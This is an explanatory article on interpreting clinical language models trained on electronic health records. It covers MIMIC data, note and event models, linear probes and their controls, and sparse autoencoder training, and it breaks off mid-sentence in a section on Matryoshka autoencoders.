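# Interpretability of clinical language models trained on electronic health records

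## Health records, the models trained on them, and what an internal feature is

Clinical language models are neural networks trained on hospital patient records. Developers build them to assign billing codes, answer questions about a patient's file and estimate risks such as death or readmission. Interpretability research studies how these models compute outputs from records, and in particular whether the numbers inside a model represent things a clinician would recognise, such as damaged heart muscle or a patient under sedation. Researchers have found many internal patterns that appear to do so. It is harder to show that such a pattern is a clinical signal, meaning a measurement that gives accurate information about a patient and continues to do so for new patients and in other hospitals.

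### What a health record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file on a patient. Part of it is free text, such as nursing notes, radiology reports and doctors' discharge summaries. The rest is coded. It includes laboratory results, drugs, vital signs and procedures, most of them timestamped, and diagnoses recorded as International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes. Professional coders assign the ICD codes after reading the signed notes, largely for billing, so a code on a hospital stay reflects the billing process as well as the disease.

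Most of the research on these models uses data from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which is the source of a series of de-identified databases called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns in intensive care between 2001 and 2012 and holds about 2 million notes, according to *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in clinical language models. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospital stays. The curators left the data uncleaned so that it would reflect routine practice, and they warn that implausible values may remain.

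A model trained on one hospital's records learns that hospital's habits along with medical knowledge, and nothing in the training separates the two. These habits include which tests the doctors order, which sedatives they prefer, and which template they use to start a note.

### Models that read notes

A language model works on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. A note model is a language model that reads the free text of clinical notes.

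Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) released the best-known early example, ClinicalBERT, in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*. They started from BERT, a general language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on either side, and continued its training on the MIMIC-III notes. They noted that using notes from a single source was a limitation, because care practices differ considerably between institutions. ClinicalBERT takes at most 512 tokens at a time, and many discharge summaries are far longer. Clinical-Longformer, a later model also trained on MIMIC, takes 4,096 tokens. Mu and Chen (2026) use both models in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* to predict death within 30 days of discharge, but they still have to cut long notes into overlapping chunks and combine the results.

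MedGemma, Google's open medical model, can also read notes but did not learn mainly from them. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with 4 billion or 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The medical text that Google added consists of question sets: 182,806 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 9,275 in the style of the US licensing exam, about 200,000 generated by a larger model, and a few smaller collections. Even the 9,809 questions about health records concern fictitious patients from a program called Synthea, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). A MedGemma feature for wound infection therefore probably comes more from general text and exam questions than from any hospital's charts. Boston's charting habits affect MedGemma less than they affect ClinicalBERT, although researchers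 often study MedGemma using MIMIC notes.

### Models that read coded events

An event model is also a transformer, but it processes coded clinical events instead of words. The running example here is FlatASCEND (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026), which learns by predicting the next event in a patient's record from the events before it. It has 14.5 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the larger MedGemma model.

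Each event becomes a single token made up of a category, an item and, for measurements, a level. For example, LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5 is a laboratory result in the top fifth (Q5) of all recorded values for troponin T, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The basic MIMIC-IV vocabulary has 220 tokens: 150 for laboratory results (30 tests at five levels each), 32 for drug classes, 22 for diagnoses and 16 for demographics and special markers. These groups account for all 220 tokens, so the vocabulary seems to have none for heart rate or blood pressure, although the notation could express them. For the work on internal features, the researchers split six drug classes into individual drugs, which brought the vocabulary to 239 tokens.

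The patient below is invented, but the tokens follow FlatASCEND's notation. A start marker comes before the first token, and an end marker or a death marker closes a complete sequence.

| Time since previous event | Token | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| none | SEX:F | Female patient |
| none | AGE:D5 | Fifth of ten age bands |
| none | LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5 | Troponin T in the top fifth |
| none | LAB:WBC:Q5 | White blood cell count in the top fifth |
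| 3 hours | MED:OPIOID | Opioid painkiller |
| none | MED:PROPOFOL | Propofol, an anaesthetic |
| none | MED:BENZO | Benzodiazepine, a sedative |
| 8 hours | LAB:SODIUM:Q3 | Sodium in the middle fifth |

This translation loses a good deal of information. A troponin value just over the Q5 boundary and one fifty times higher become the same token. A test that nobody ordered produces no token, so a troponin token already shows that a doctor suspected something. Other event models make different choices. BEHRT, CLMBR and MOTOR keep only the codes and drop the measured values, while ETHOS uses up to seven tokens for one event, according to the review in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

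FlatASCEND turns each token into a list of 384 numbers before any further computation. For laboratory results that list is a sum of two learned parts:

vector(LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5) = vector(troponin T) + vector(Q5)

The Q5 part is the same for every test because the designers wanted levels to behave consistently across tests. A direction for "very high" is therefore built into the input, and finding one there only confirms a design decision. Another term encodes the time since the previous event. The model then passes the input through eight layers and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token and estimate when it will occur.

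The finished model's behaviour shows what kind of patterns it learns. Sainsbury and colleagues inserted a drug token into real patient histories, let the model continue the record, and compared the result with a continuation after a different token. Steroid tokens raised later glucose levels in the model's continuations, as steroids do in patients. Insulin tokens also raised them, although insulin lowers glucose. Doctors give insulin to people whose glucose is already high, and the model had learned that association from the record. Across ten comparisons on MIMIC-IV, the model recovered a drug's known direct effect in four.

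The model initially transferred poorly to other hospitals. The researchers trained separate versions on MIMIC-IV and on INSPECT, a Stanford data set of about 19,000 outpatients, then applied the MIMIC version unchanged to eICU, which covers 200,859 intensive-care stays in 208 US hospitals. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain at each step, rose from 6.3 to 776. This was worse than assigning equal probability to all 220 tokens, which would have scored 220. The main reason was a difference in how the data sets recorded diagnoses, which made up 18.1% of tokens in eICU but 1.5% in MIMIC-IV. About half an hour of further training on eICU data lowered perplexity to 27.4.

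### Hidden states and directions

A token's hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers that a model holds for it at a given layer. In FlatASCEND, this list has 384 entries at every layer. Each layer updates the hidden state in two steps. Attention first brings in information from other positions, with weights that determine how much comes from each. A small network then transforms the result. By the later layers, the hidden state at MED:PROPOFOL in the table can therefore reflect the drug itself, the opioid beside it and the troponin result three hours earlier.

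The positions of hidden states relative to one another reflect meaning. Alsentzer and colleagues looked up which words lay closest to "glucose". In BioBERT, a BERT model trained on research articles, the neighbours were "insulin", "exhaustion" and "dioxide"; in ClinicalBERT they were "potassium", "sodium" and "sugar", other things that a routine blood test measures. Most interpretability work also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If h is a token's hidden state and d is the concept's direction, with length one, the dot product h · d (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives the strength of the concept on that token. This working assumption may not hold for every concept.

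Looking for concepts in individual neurons, the entries of the list, usually fails because a single neuron responds to unrelated things. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), a study of automatic ICD coding, adopts the standard explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap.

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two entries and the model must represent three concepts: sedation along (1, 0), high troponin along (−0.5, 0.87) and warfarin, a blood thinner, along (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the value −0.5 both on a token with high troponin alone and on a token with warfarin alone, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The dot products with the three directions can. With troponin alone, the dot product is 1 along the troponin direction and −0.5 along the other two, so ignoring negative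 values leaves only troponin. When sedation and high troponin occur together, however, the dot product along each of their directions is only about 0.5. Packing concepts this way works well when few of them are active at once, which is plausible for clinical events.

Researchers use two tools to look for directions. One is a probe, a simple classifier they train on hidden states with known labels to test whether the states contain a concept chosen in advance. If the probe classifies new patients correctly, the hidden states hold information that distinguishes the labeled groups.

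A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. It learns directions that reconstruct the hidden states well, without being given concepts in advance, and people name the directions afterwards.

Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which has a direction and, on any given token, a strength. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) describes dictionaries trained at ten points in FlatASCEND, from the input to the final output. Each dictionary has 3,072 features, of which 16 are active on any token. Feature 696 in the middle of the MIMIC-IV model responds most to benzodiazepines and also to opioids and propofol, the combination used to sedate ventilated patients. Feature 2187 responds most to LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5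 and also to high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement.

### What explanations at the input leave out

Before anyone trained autoencoders on clinical models, researchers explained predictions by scoring the inputs. The easiest scores to obtain are the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. SHAP, a more careful method based on game theory, scores each input by the average change in the output when that input is added to those before it, over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of death with neither of two events in the record, 30% with high troponin alone, 20% with the drug norepinephrine alone and 60% with both. Troponin adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 30. Norepinephrine's score is 20, and the two scores add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%.

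These scores refer to something a clinician can check in the chart, an advantage over numbered features, which somebody still has to name. However, Wu and colleagues consider SHAP too computationally demanding for ICD coding, where a note runs to thousands of tokens and the model chooses among a very large number of codes. The scores also depend on how "absent" is defined. Yeo and colleagues test three versions: deleting an event, replacing its value with the typical one, or substituting the same patient's nearest other reading.

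There is even more reason to doubt attention weights as explanations. Mu and Chen cite work by Jain and Wallace from 2019 showing that attention weights can correlate poorly with a model's output. An attention weight measures how much a position contributes, but not what information that position holds or how later layers use it. Wu and colleagues describe a coding model that put high attention on the word "and" when predicting the ICD code for postoperative wound infection, which looks like an obvious error. When they decomposed the hidden state at "and" with a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature for failure of wound healing, which presumably came from the surrounding phrase about wound breakdown. They concluded that the attention weight had identified the right position, even though the word there was misleading.

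SHAP and attention identify which inputs mattered but not the concept that the model formed from them, as Sainsbury and colleagues argue in their autoencoder study. Hidden-state methods aim to fill this gap. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) recommends autoencoders to clinicians on similar grounds, but as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools".

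### Five claims in one

Anyone who calls feature 2187 a clinical signal of heart damage makes five claims at once.

One is that the hidden state contains the information. This is nearly trivial at the troponin token, because the input vector contains the result. It becomes interesting at tokens from hours later in the record, where the hidden state contains the result only if the model has carried it forward.

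The feature's name must also fit what the feature responds to. High troponin accounts for 30% of feature 2187's activations, so the label leaves out most of its activity. Names also depend on who chooses them. Metzger and colleagues point out that physicians shown a feature for "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" might call it myocardial infarction or unstable angina, which are different diagnoses.

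A third claim is that the feature recurs when someone retrains the dictionary. Training starts from random numbers, so each run gives a different dictionary for the same model. In FlatASCEND's middle layers, Sainsbury and colleagues found close counterparts across three runs for only 21% of features, and they advise against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

The model's output also has to depend on the feature, because a network can hold information that it never uses. Researchers test this by ablation, removing the feature's contribution from the hidden state, or by steering, which strengthens it. Sainsbury and colleagues ablated features for slow blood clotting to see whether the model's response to warfarin would change, but the effect was never clearly different from that of removing random features.

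The last claim is that the feature's value indicates something about patients that also holds elsewhere. Feature 2187 was the strongest single predictor of death among the MIMIC-IV features, but the patients in the top fifth of its values would differ between a hospital that tests troponin in every admission and one that tests only suspected heart attacks. This claim can fail even when all the others hold. Mu and Chen worry about note models that exploit templates, separators and boilerplate. A feature for a discharge template could be present in the hidden state, be accurately named, reappear in every dictionary and drive the prediction, and still mean nothing at a hospital with different forms.

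## Testing whether a clinical concept can be read from the hidden states

Researchers check whether a model's hidden states contain a clinical concept by training a probe on them while keeping the model fixed. Alain and Bengio described probes for the intermediate layers of neural networks in 2016, and later researchers used them to study how BERT represents sentence structure. Clinical researchers now probe much larger models. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) probed eleven open models to find out whether their hidden states show which organ system a hospital stay mainly concerned.

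### Building a probe

A probe needs labelled notes, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues took discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and labelled them using the ICD-9 codes that hospital coders had assigned. ICD-9 has thousands of codes, probably too many to separate in the hidden states, so they kept only the primary code of each stay and grouped the codes into 17 chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They limited each chapter to 1,000 notes, which gave a corpus of 8,617 notes. For the circulatory chapter, a note is labelled 1 if its primary code is in that chapter and 0 otherwise.

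A note has hundreds or thousands of tokens, each with its own hidden state, while the classifier needs a single list of numbers per note. One option is to use the hidden state of the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, only that state can draw on the whole note. However, its main job is to predict the next token, which after a discharge summary could be almost anything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore averaged over all T tokens of the note:

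h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed for whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. They used the last token instead of an average over tokens, which made sense because every input ended with a yes/no question about the answer, so the next token had to be the verdict. Averaging also dilutes short mentions. If a note of 2,000 tokens mentions a wound infection in ten of them, those ten make up 0.5% of the average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists alternatives, including the highest score on any token and an average with learned weights.

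The researchers then divide the notes into a training set and a test set, and should keep all notes from one patient in the same set. For example, a patient may have four admissions for heart failure, and each time the doctor copies the medical history from the previous summary. If three of these notes are in the training set and one is in the test set, a probe can score well by matching the copied phrases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same rule to hidden states from a single chain of reasoning, which also closely resemble one another.

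Vaidyanathan and colleagues say they split their data by patient, but their appendix reports the main results for a split by note. When they repeated the analysis of one Qwen model with a strict split by patient, the test AUC fell only from 0.881 to 0.877, so having the same patients in the training and test sets explains little of that result.

The usual classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability p:

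p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the following quantity as small as possible. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives it in this form:

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N training notes, and y is a note's label. The first part grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part penalises large weights, and researchers choose α on separate data. The penalty matters because each hidden state in these models has 2,560 to 5,376 entries, while half of the corpus is only about 4,300 notes. When a hidden state has at least as many entries as there are training notes, some choice of weights will almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

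A simpler method needs no training. The difference-of-means direction d is the average hidden state of the notes with the concept minus the average of the notes without it:

d = mean(h for y = 1) − mean(h for y = 0)

score(h) = h · d / ‖d‖

Logistic regression can exploit any incidental difference that separates the training notes, and the difference of means does this less. Mishra and colleagues compared the two after rewriting 500 exam questions in four styles. They trained both on the textbook style, where the logistic probe reached an average AUC of 0.775. Its AUC fell by an average of 0.095 in the other three styles, with the largest drop on clinical notes. The AUC of the difference-of-means direction fell by 0.075, and on clinical notes it was higher than that of logistic regression in all four models, by an average of 0.070. They concluded that the logistic probe had overfitted to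 the textbook style.

They also found that a probe's p is a poor estimate of probability, even when the probe ranks well. On average, p differed from the observed frequency by about 34 percentage points, and a standard correction reduced the gap to about 14.

### Controls

Researchers check that a probe has not just fitted noise by shuffling the labels among the training notes, retraining the probe, and scoring it on the true test labels. The AUC should be close to 0.5. Mishra and colleagues got 0.488. This control catches overfitting and errors in the procedure, but a probe that relies on something trivial, such as the length of the note, will still pass.

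Plain word counts are a much harder baseline for a probe to beat than shuffled labels. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained probes on 22 language models to predict how strong the evidence behind a medical claim was, on a four-grade scale. The probes used the hidden state of the last token in each of 20,611 short claims from sources such as trial reports and screening guidelines. Their median AUC was 0.718, against 0.448 with shuffled labels, but a classifier that used only how often words and fragments of words occurred, with less weight on common ones, reached 0.789. Adding the hidden states to the word counts made the result worse in most models and better in none.

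The probe had mainly learned the vocabulary associated with each source. When Tayebi Arasteh trained it on claims from two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

An untrained model is a useful control for a related reason. It has the same architecture as the real model but random weights, so a probe that works on it can't be detecting anything the model learned. Such a probe can work surprisingly well, and a short calculation shows why. Before the first layer, each token's hidden state is a fixed vector for that vocabulary item. If item j has the vector e_j and occurs c_j times in a note, the average over the note is

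h = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_V e_V) / T

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A linear probe on this average gives each item its own weight, w · e_j, and adds up the weights of the items in the note. It is therefore a word-count classifier, and this remains true if the vectors e_j are random.

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, probed Llama-based models for opposing drug classes, such as drugs that activate a receptor (agonists) and drugs that block it (antagonists). Probes on single tokens did poorly, but probes on the summed hidden states of the class name's tokens were nearly perfect, even before the first layer. However, the prompts contained the class name, so a probe that could distinguish the words "agonists" and "antagonists" would have done just as well, probably even on an untrained model.

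### A concept that the model does not use

A probe can pass the shuffled-label control and still detect a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 when troponin is high, and the second is 1 when the patient takes warfarin. The later layers compute the risk of death from the first entry only, as σ(2h₁ − 1), so a probe can detect warfarin use from the second entry even though that entry doesn't affect the predicted risk.

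| Patient | Hidden state | Takes warfarin | Model's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | yes | 73% |
| B | (1, 0) | no | 73% |
| C | (0, 1) | yes | 27% |
| D | (0, 0) | no | 27% |

A probe for warfarin with w = (0, 10) and b = −5 gives A and C a probability of 99.3% and B and D a probability of 0.7%, so its AUC is 1. The difference-of-means direction, (0.5, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (0, 1), also separates the groups perfectly. Setting the second entry of every patient's hidden state to zero leaves all four risks unchanged. The hidden states contain information about warfarin because it was in the input tokens, but no later step in the risk calculation uses it.

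Something similar may happen in real models. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the evidence grade, they were right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Probes on the same models were right 47% of the time. Adding the grade direction to the hidden states of six models changed how certain their answers sounded no more than adding a random direction did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a sharper contrast in II-Medical-8B, a Qwen model with extra medical training. When they asked it to choose the chapter, it gave the same answer for about 98% of notes, although its hidden states separated the correct chapter from the others more strongly than those of any other model they tested.

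### Organ systems in eleven models

The eleven models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Five are Qwen models and six are Gemma models, including two versions of MedGemma. On ten of them, the logistic probe reached an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 across the 17 chapters, which means it would rank a note from a given chapter above a note from another chapter about nine times out of ten. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat this as a ceiling for what any linear method could read from the same layer, and the best single features from sparse autoencoders came fairly close to it.

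The chapters were almost equally readable at every layer. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a consistent circuit for each chapter throughout the network. Word counts offer a simpler explanation. The averaged hidden state reflects the note's vocabulary before the first layer, and each layer adds to the hidden state without erasing what was there, so the same information could stay readable in later layers. A word-count classifier and an untrained model would help to decide between these explanations, but the study includes neither. In a separate test, the selected features rarely responded to the bare name of a diagnosis. They are therefore unlikely to be simply detecting disease names, but vocabulary could still have a broader effect.

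The notes may also contain the answer. The researchers kept every section of the discharge summary in the prompts for the classification task, including "Discharge Diagnosis", and they describe no step that removes that section before probing. If the probes saw it as well, part of their success comes from text that states the diagnosis.

The researchers also tested whether the chapter directions work on a different kind of text. They took directions from the discharge summaries of the five Qwen models and applied them, without any refitting, to excerpts from a collection of patient questions. Because an AUC of 0.5 means guessing, they measured how much of the separation above 0.5 remained:

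retention = (AUC on the new text − 0.5) / (AUC on discharge summaries − 0.5)

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, had an AUC of 0.815 on the new text and 0.868 on the summaries, so its margin over the chance level of 0.5 was 86% as large on the new text (0.315 / 0.368). For Qwen3-8B-Base, the AUCs were 0.630 and 0.792, and the margin was 45% as large. All five results were far better than chance, but an AUC of 0.630 would be of little practical use. These figures are for the directions, not the logistic probe, and the paper reports none for the Gemma models.

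Transfer can be much worse for other concepts. When Mishra and colleagues moved their probe for correct answers from US licensing questions to Indian entrance exams, its AUC fell by 0.21, leaving only about a quarter of its margin above chance. The AUC fell by 0.12 on a third set of exam questions, while changing the medical specialty lowered it by only 0.03. They ruled out differences in question format as the cause of the largest drop and suspect the way examiners write wrong answers. Neither team tested a concept on patient records from a second hospital.

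### What ICD codes can and cannot verify

The quality of a probe's labels limits how good the probe can be, and ICD codes are questionable labels. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that coders sometimes carry codes over from earlier stays or add them for billing. Using only the primary code and grouping codes by chapter reduces this problem, but others remain.

A probe trained on diagnosis codes measures how well the hidden states predict a coder's decision, since the coders worked from the same notes as the model. If the doctors missed a heart attack, neither the discharge summary nor the codes will mention it, and a probe that predicts no heart attack will be counted as correct even though the patient had one.

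Another problem is that each stay has only one primary code, while hospital patients often have several serious diseases. A patient with severe heart failure who comes in with pneumonia counts as respiratory, and therefore as a negative example for the circulatory probe, even if half of the summary is about the heart. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, found the kind of errors this would produce. Their probe assigned 64 of 240 stays with kidney failure as the primary diagnosis to infection. Severe infection often causes kidney failure, so the probe may have described some of those patients correctly and still been marked wrong.

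In the list of chapters that Vaidyanathan and colleagues print, the names and code ranges don't match from code 390 onwards. For example, ICD-9 codes 390 to 459 are circulatory diseases, but the list calls them diseases of the sense organs. Only 89 notes fall into that row, which fits eye and ear diseases better than heart disease, so perhaps only the printed ranges are wrong. The counts also add up to 9,217 notes instead of 8,617. Wrong names don't affect how well a probe works, but anyone who wants to call a direction "circulatory" needs the names to be right.

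### Frozen language models as encoders of records

Some researchers use the same procedure for a practical purpose. They use a language model as a fixed encoder, which turns a record into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on those numbers. Their results are useful here because these researchers usually compare the hidden states with strong alternatives.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 13,645 MIMIC-IV admissions in seven diagnostic categories, after removing the sections of the discharge summary that state the diagnosis. A linear probe on the averaged hidden states of MedGemma-27B, which also received drugs and laboratory results as text, chose the correct category for 88.9% of test admissions. LAAT, a much smaller network that they trained specifically for coding notes, got 88.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They split the data by admission, not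 by patient, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets.

They then masked about 93,000 words that reveal a diagnosis, such as "sepsis" and "heart failure", and retrained the probe. Under a lenient score that counts mix-ups within two pairs of related categories as correct, accuracy was 92.2% with the masking and 91.8% without it. They concluded that the probe relies on the surrounding clinical context. That seems right, but the context still includes words that hint at the diagnosis, such as the names of chemotherapy drugs. Under the same lenient score, the probe reached 88.4% at layer 2 of 62, which suggests that most of the useful information is available after very little processing.

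Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, made the comparison with counts that is missing from the organ-system study. They converted the coded records of 6,739 Stanford patients into plain-text lists, encoded them with a general language model, and trained logistic regressions for 15 prediction tasks, such as readmission or a low platelet count. The average AUC was 0.769, the same as for CLMBR-T-Base, an event model trained on 2.57 million records from the same health system. A decision-tree method using counts of the codes and values in each record reached 0.777. BioClinicalBERT, a variant of ClinicalBERT, scored much lower, at 0.705.

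The language model was more useful when labels were scarce, since the counts needed 64 or more labelled examples of each outcome to match it on many tasks. It also scored higher on the UK Biobank, a British cohort of about 387,000 people, with 0.751 against 0.736 for the event model and 0.708 for counts. Only 16% of the British codes had a match in the event model's vocabulary, while the language model could use the description of any code. The hidden states therefore contain some information that simple counts lack, but the advantage is small and depends on the setting.

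### Ages, drugs and laboratory values

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) looked for the layers in which five models process medical knowledge, using prompts about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. They removed layers one at a time to see how much the answers worsened, replaced the output of one layer with the output from a different prompt, measured how sensitive each layer's weights were, and plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. In Llama 3.3-70B, most of the medical knowledge seemed to be in the first half of the layers, with age in the first few and drugs between layers 15 and 45. This is compatible with organ systems being readable at every depth, because a concept can remain readable in layers that don't use it.

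In most of the models, drugs clustered more by medical specialty than by how they work, so a probe for a drug's mechanism might succeed by detecting the specialty. At one layer, age followed a curve with a break between 17 and 18, which a linear probe would fit badly. However, the curve comes from UMAP, a plotting method that distorts distances to fit them into two dimensions, so the original hidden states may be more regular.

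Laboratory values are central to hospital records, but very little work examines how clinical models represent them, and apparently no published probe tests whether a model represents a value as normal or abnormal. The closest evidence is indirect. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) cites linear probes that recover the value of a number from the hidden states of general language models. In *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026), a network trained to fill in missing hospital measurements grouped results by type of test without being given the tests' names. This grouping separates sodium results from potassium results, but not high sodium results from normal ones.

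Other studies test only the models' outputs. *LabTOP* (2025) describes a model that predicts laboratory results from MIMIC-IV records, with an average normalised error of 0.051 on normal results and 0.084 on abnormal ones. Simpler methods also made larger errors on abnormal results, so these are probably harder to predict. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, gave 17 language models 1,624 questions about numbers in clinical notes. Most could find a value in a note more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on comparing or combining values. Additional medical training sometimes lowered performance by more than 30%.

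FlatASCEND's tokens can't settle the question either, because the top fifth for sodium may well include values that a doctor would call normal.

A good probe for normal ranges would need notes in which neither the name of the test nor the number is enough on its own to tell whether a result is normal. Potassium is normally between about 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L, and the white cell count between about 4.5 and 11 thousand per microlitre. A value of 4.0 is normal for potassium but low for white cells, and 8.0 is dangerously high for potassium but normal for white cells. If a data set contains these four combinations equally often, each test name and each number appears equally often in normal and abnormal results. A linear classifier on word counts then has an AUC of exactly 0.5, and a probe that does better must be using hidden states in which the model has combined the number with the test.

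## Training a sparse autoencoder on a clinical model

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The directions it learns describe the model, but they also depend on the researchers' choice of layer, dictionary size, number of features active at once and text for training the autoencoder.

### From hidden states to features

Researchers first run patient records through the model and collect its hidden states. Sainsbury and colleagues recorded them at ten points in FlatASCEND: the input, the output of each of the eight layers, and the output after a final rescaling. One pass through the model supplies all ten, but they trained a separate autoencoder for each point, using 10,000 steps with 16 patients per step. Wu and colleagues, who worked with clinical notes, discarded the padding tokens that fill short notes up to a standard length, because these would otherwise have dominated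 every batch.

The encoder then gives every feature a provisional strength. If h is the hidden state, the strengths are

a = W_enc h + b_enc

where W_enc is a table of weights and b_enc a list of constants. In FlatASCEND, h has 384 entries and a has 3,072, one for each feature. Next, the autoencoder sets all but a few of these strengths to zero, which leaves a sparse list z. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from what remains:

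ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, M is the size of the dictionary and b_dec is another list of constants. For each FlatASCEND token, only 16 of the 3,072 terms are non-zero. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². After each step the researchers rescale every direction to length one so that feature strengths are comparable.

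Each FlatASCEND autoencoder has about 2.4 million weights, so the ten together have more than the 14.5 million in the model they describe. The limit on active features keeps such a large dictionary from being useless. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the hidden state exactly, using one feature for the positive part of each of the 384 entries and another for the negative part. Those 768 features would only reproduce the neurons, which are hard to interpret.

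The training objective contains no terms for diagnoses, drugs or outcomes. Researchers hope the learned features will still have clinical meaning, because a small number of clinical concepts should be an efficient way to rebuild the hidden state.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has three entries, h = (3, 0.5, 1), and the dictionary has four features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder weights equal the directions, all constants are zero, and K, the number of features kept, is 2.

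| Feature | Direction | Provisional strength | Strength after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| High troponin | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| High white cell count | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| High troponin with high white cell count | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 0.66, 0.88). Subtracting it from h leaves (0, −0.16, 0.12), so the squared error is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04. The squared length of h is 10.25, so the two features capture nearly all of it.

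Without the combined feature, the best two features would be sedation and white cell count. The reconstruction would be (3, 0, 1) and the error 0.25, about six times as large. Training therefore favours a combined feature whenever two findings often occur together, because it covers both with only one of the K places. FlatASCEND's feature 2187 also combines these two findings. It may reflect something the model treats as a unit, or it may only be an efficient way to use 16 places.

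Raising K to 3 in the example would also include the white cell feature, and the error would rise to 0.80 because two features would account for the same part of h. Training reduces this double counting because the encoder weights can differ from the directions.

### L1, TopK and Matryoshka

Early autoencoders controlled the number of active features with an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the total strength of all features:

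z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Wu and colleagues used this method in 2024 to train a dictionary of 6,144 features on a medical language model with 110 million parameters.

The L1 penalty solves the copying problem but also makes features too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a single feature with true strength s accounts for the whole hidden state. The autoencoder's estimate of that strength, z, is the value that minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. If λ is 1, a true strength of 3 comes out at 2.5, 1 comes out at 0.5, and 0.4 comes out at 0. Anyone reading the strength as a measure of severity would underestimate mild cases the most, proportionally.

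TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep the K largest strengths:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

TopK removes the cause of shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active features directly. But it gives every token the same number, whether the token is a routine sodium result or a vasopressor (a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure) for a patient in shock. BatchTopK chooses the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero. Its penalty depends only on how many features are active, so it doesn't push strengths down either. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used JumpReLU for a set of public dictionaries covering three general Qwen3 models.

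Large dictionaries have another weakness. A general feature can split into several narrow ones, or a narrow one can absorb part of it. A dictionary might, for example, contain a feature for warfarin and another for blood thinners that responds to every blood thinner except warfarin. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this by rebuilding the hidden state several times from growing portions of the dictionary:

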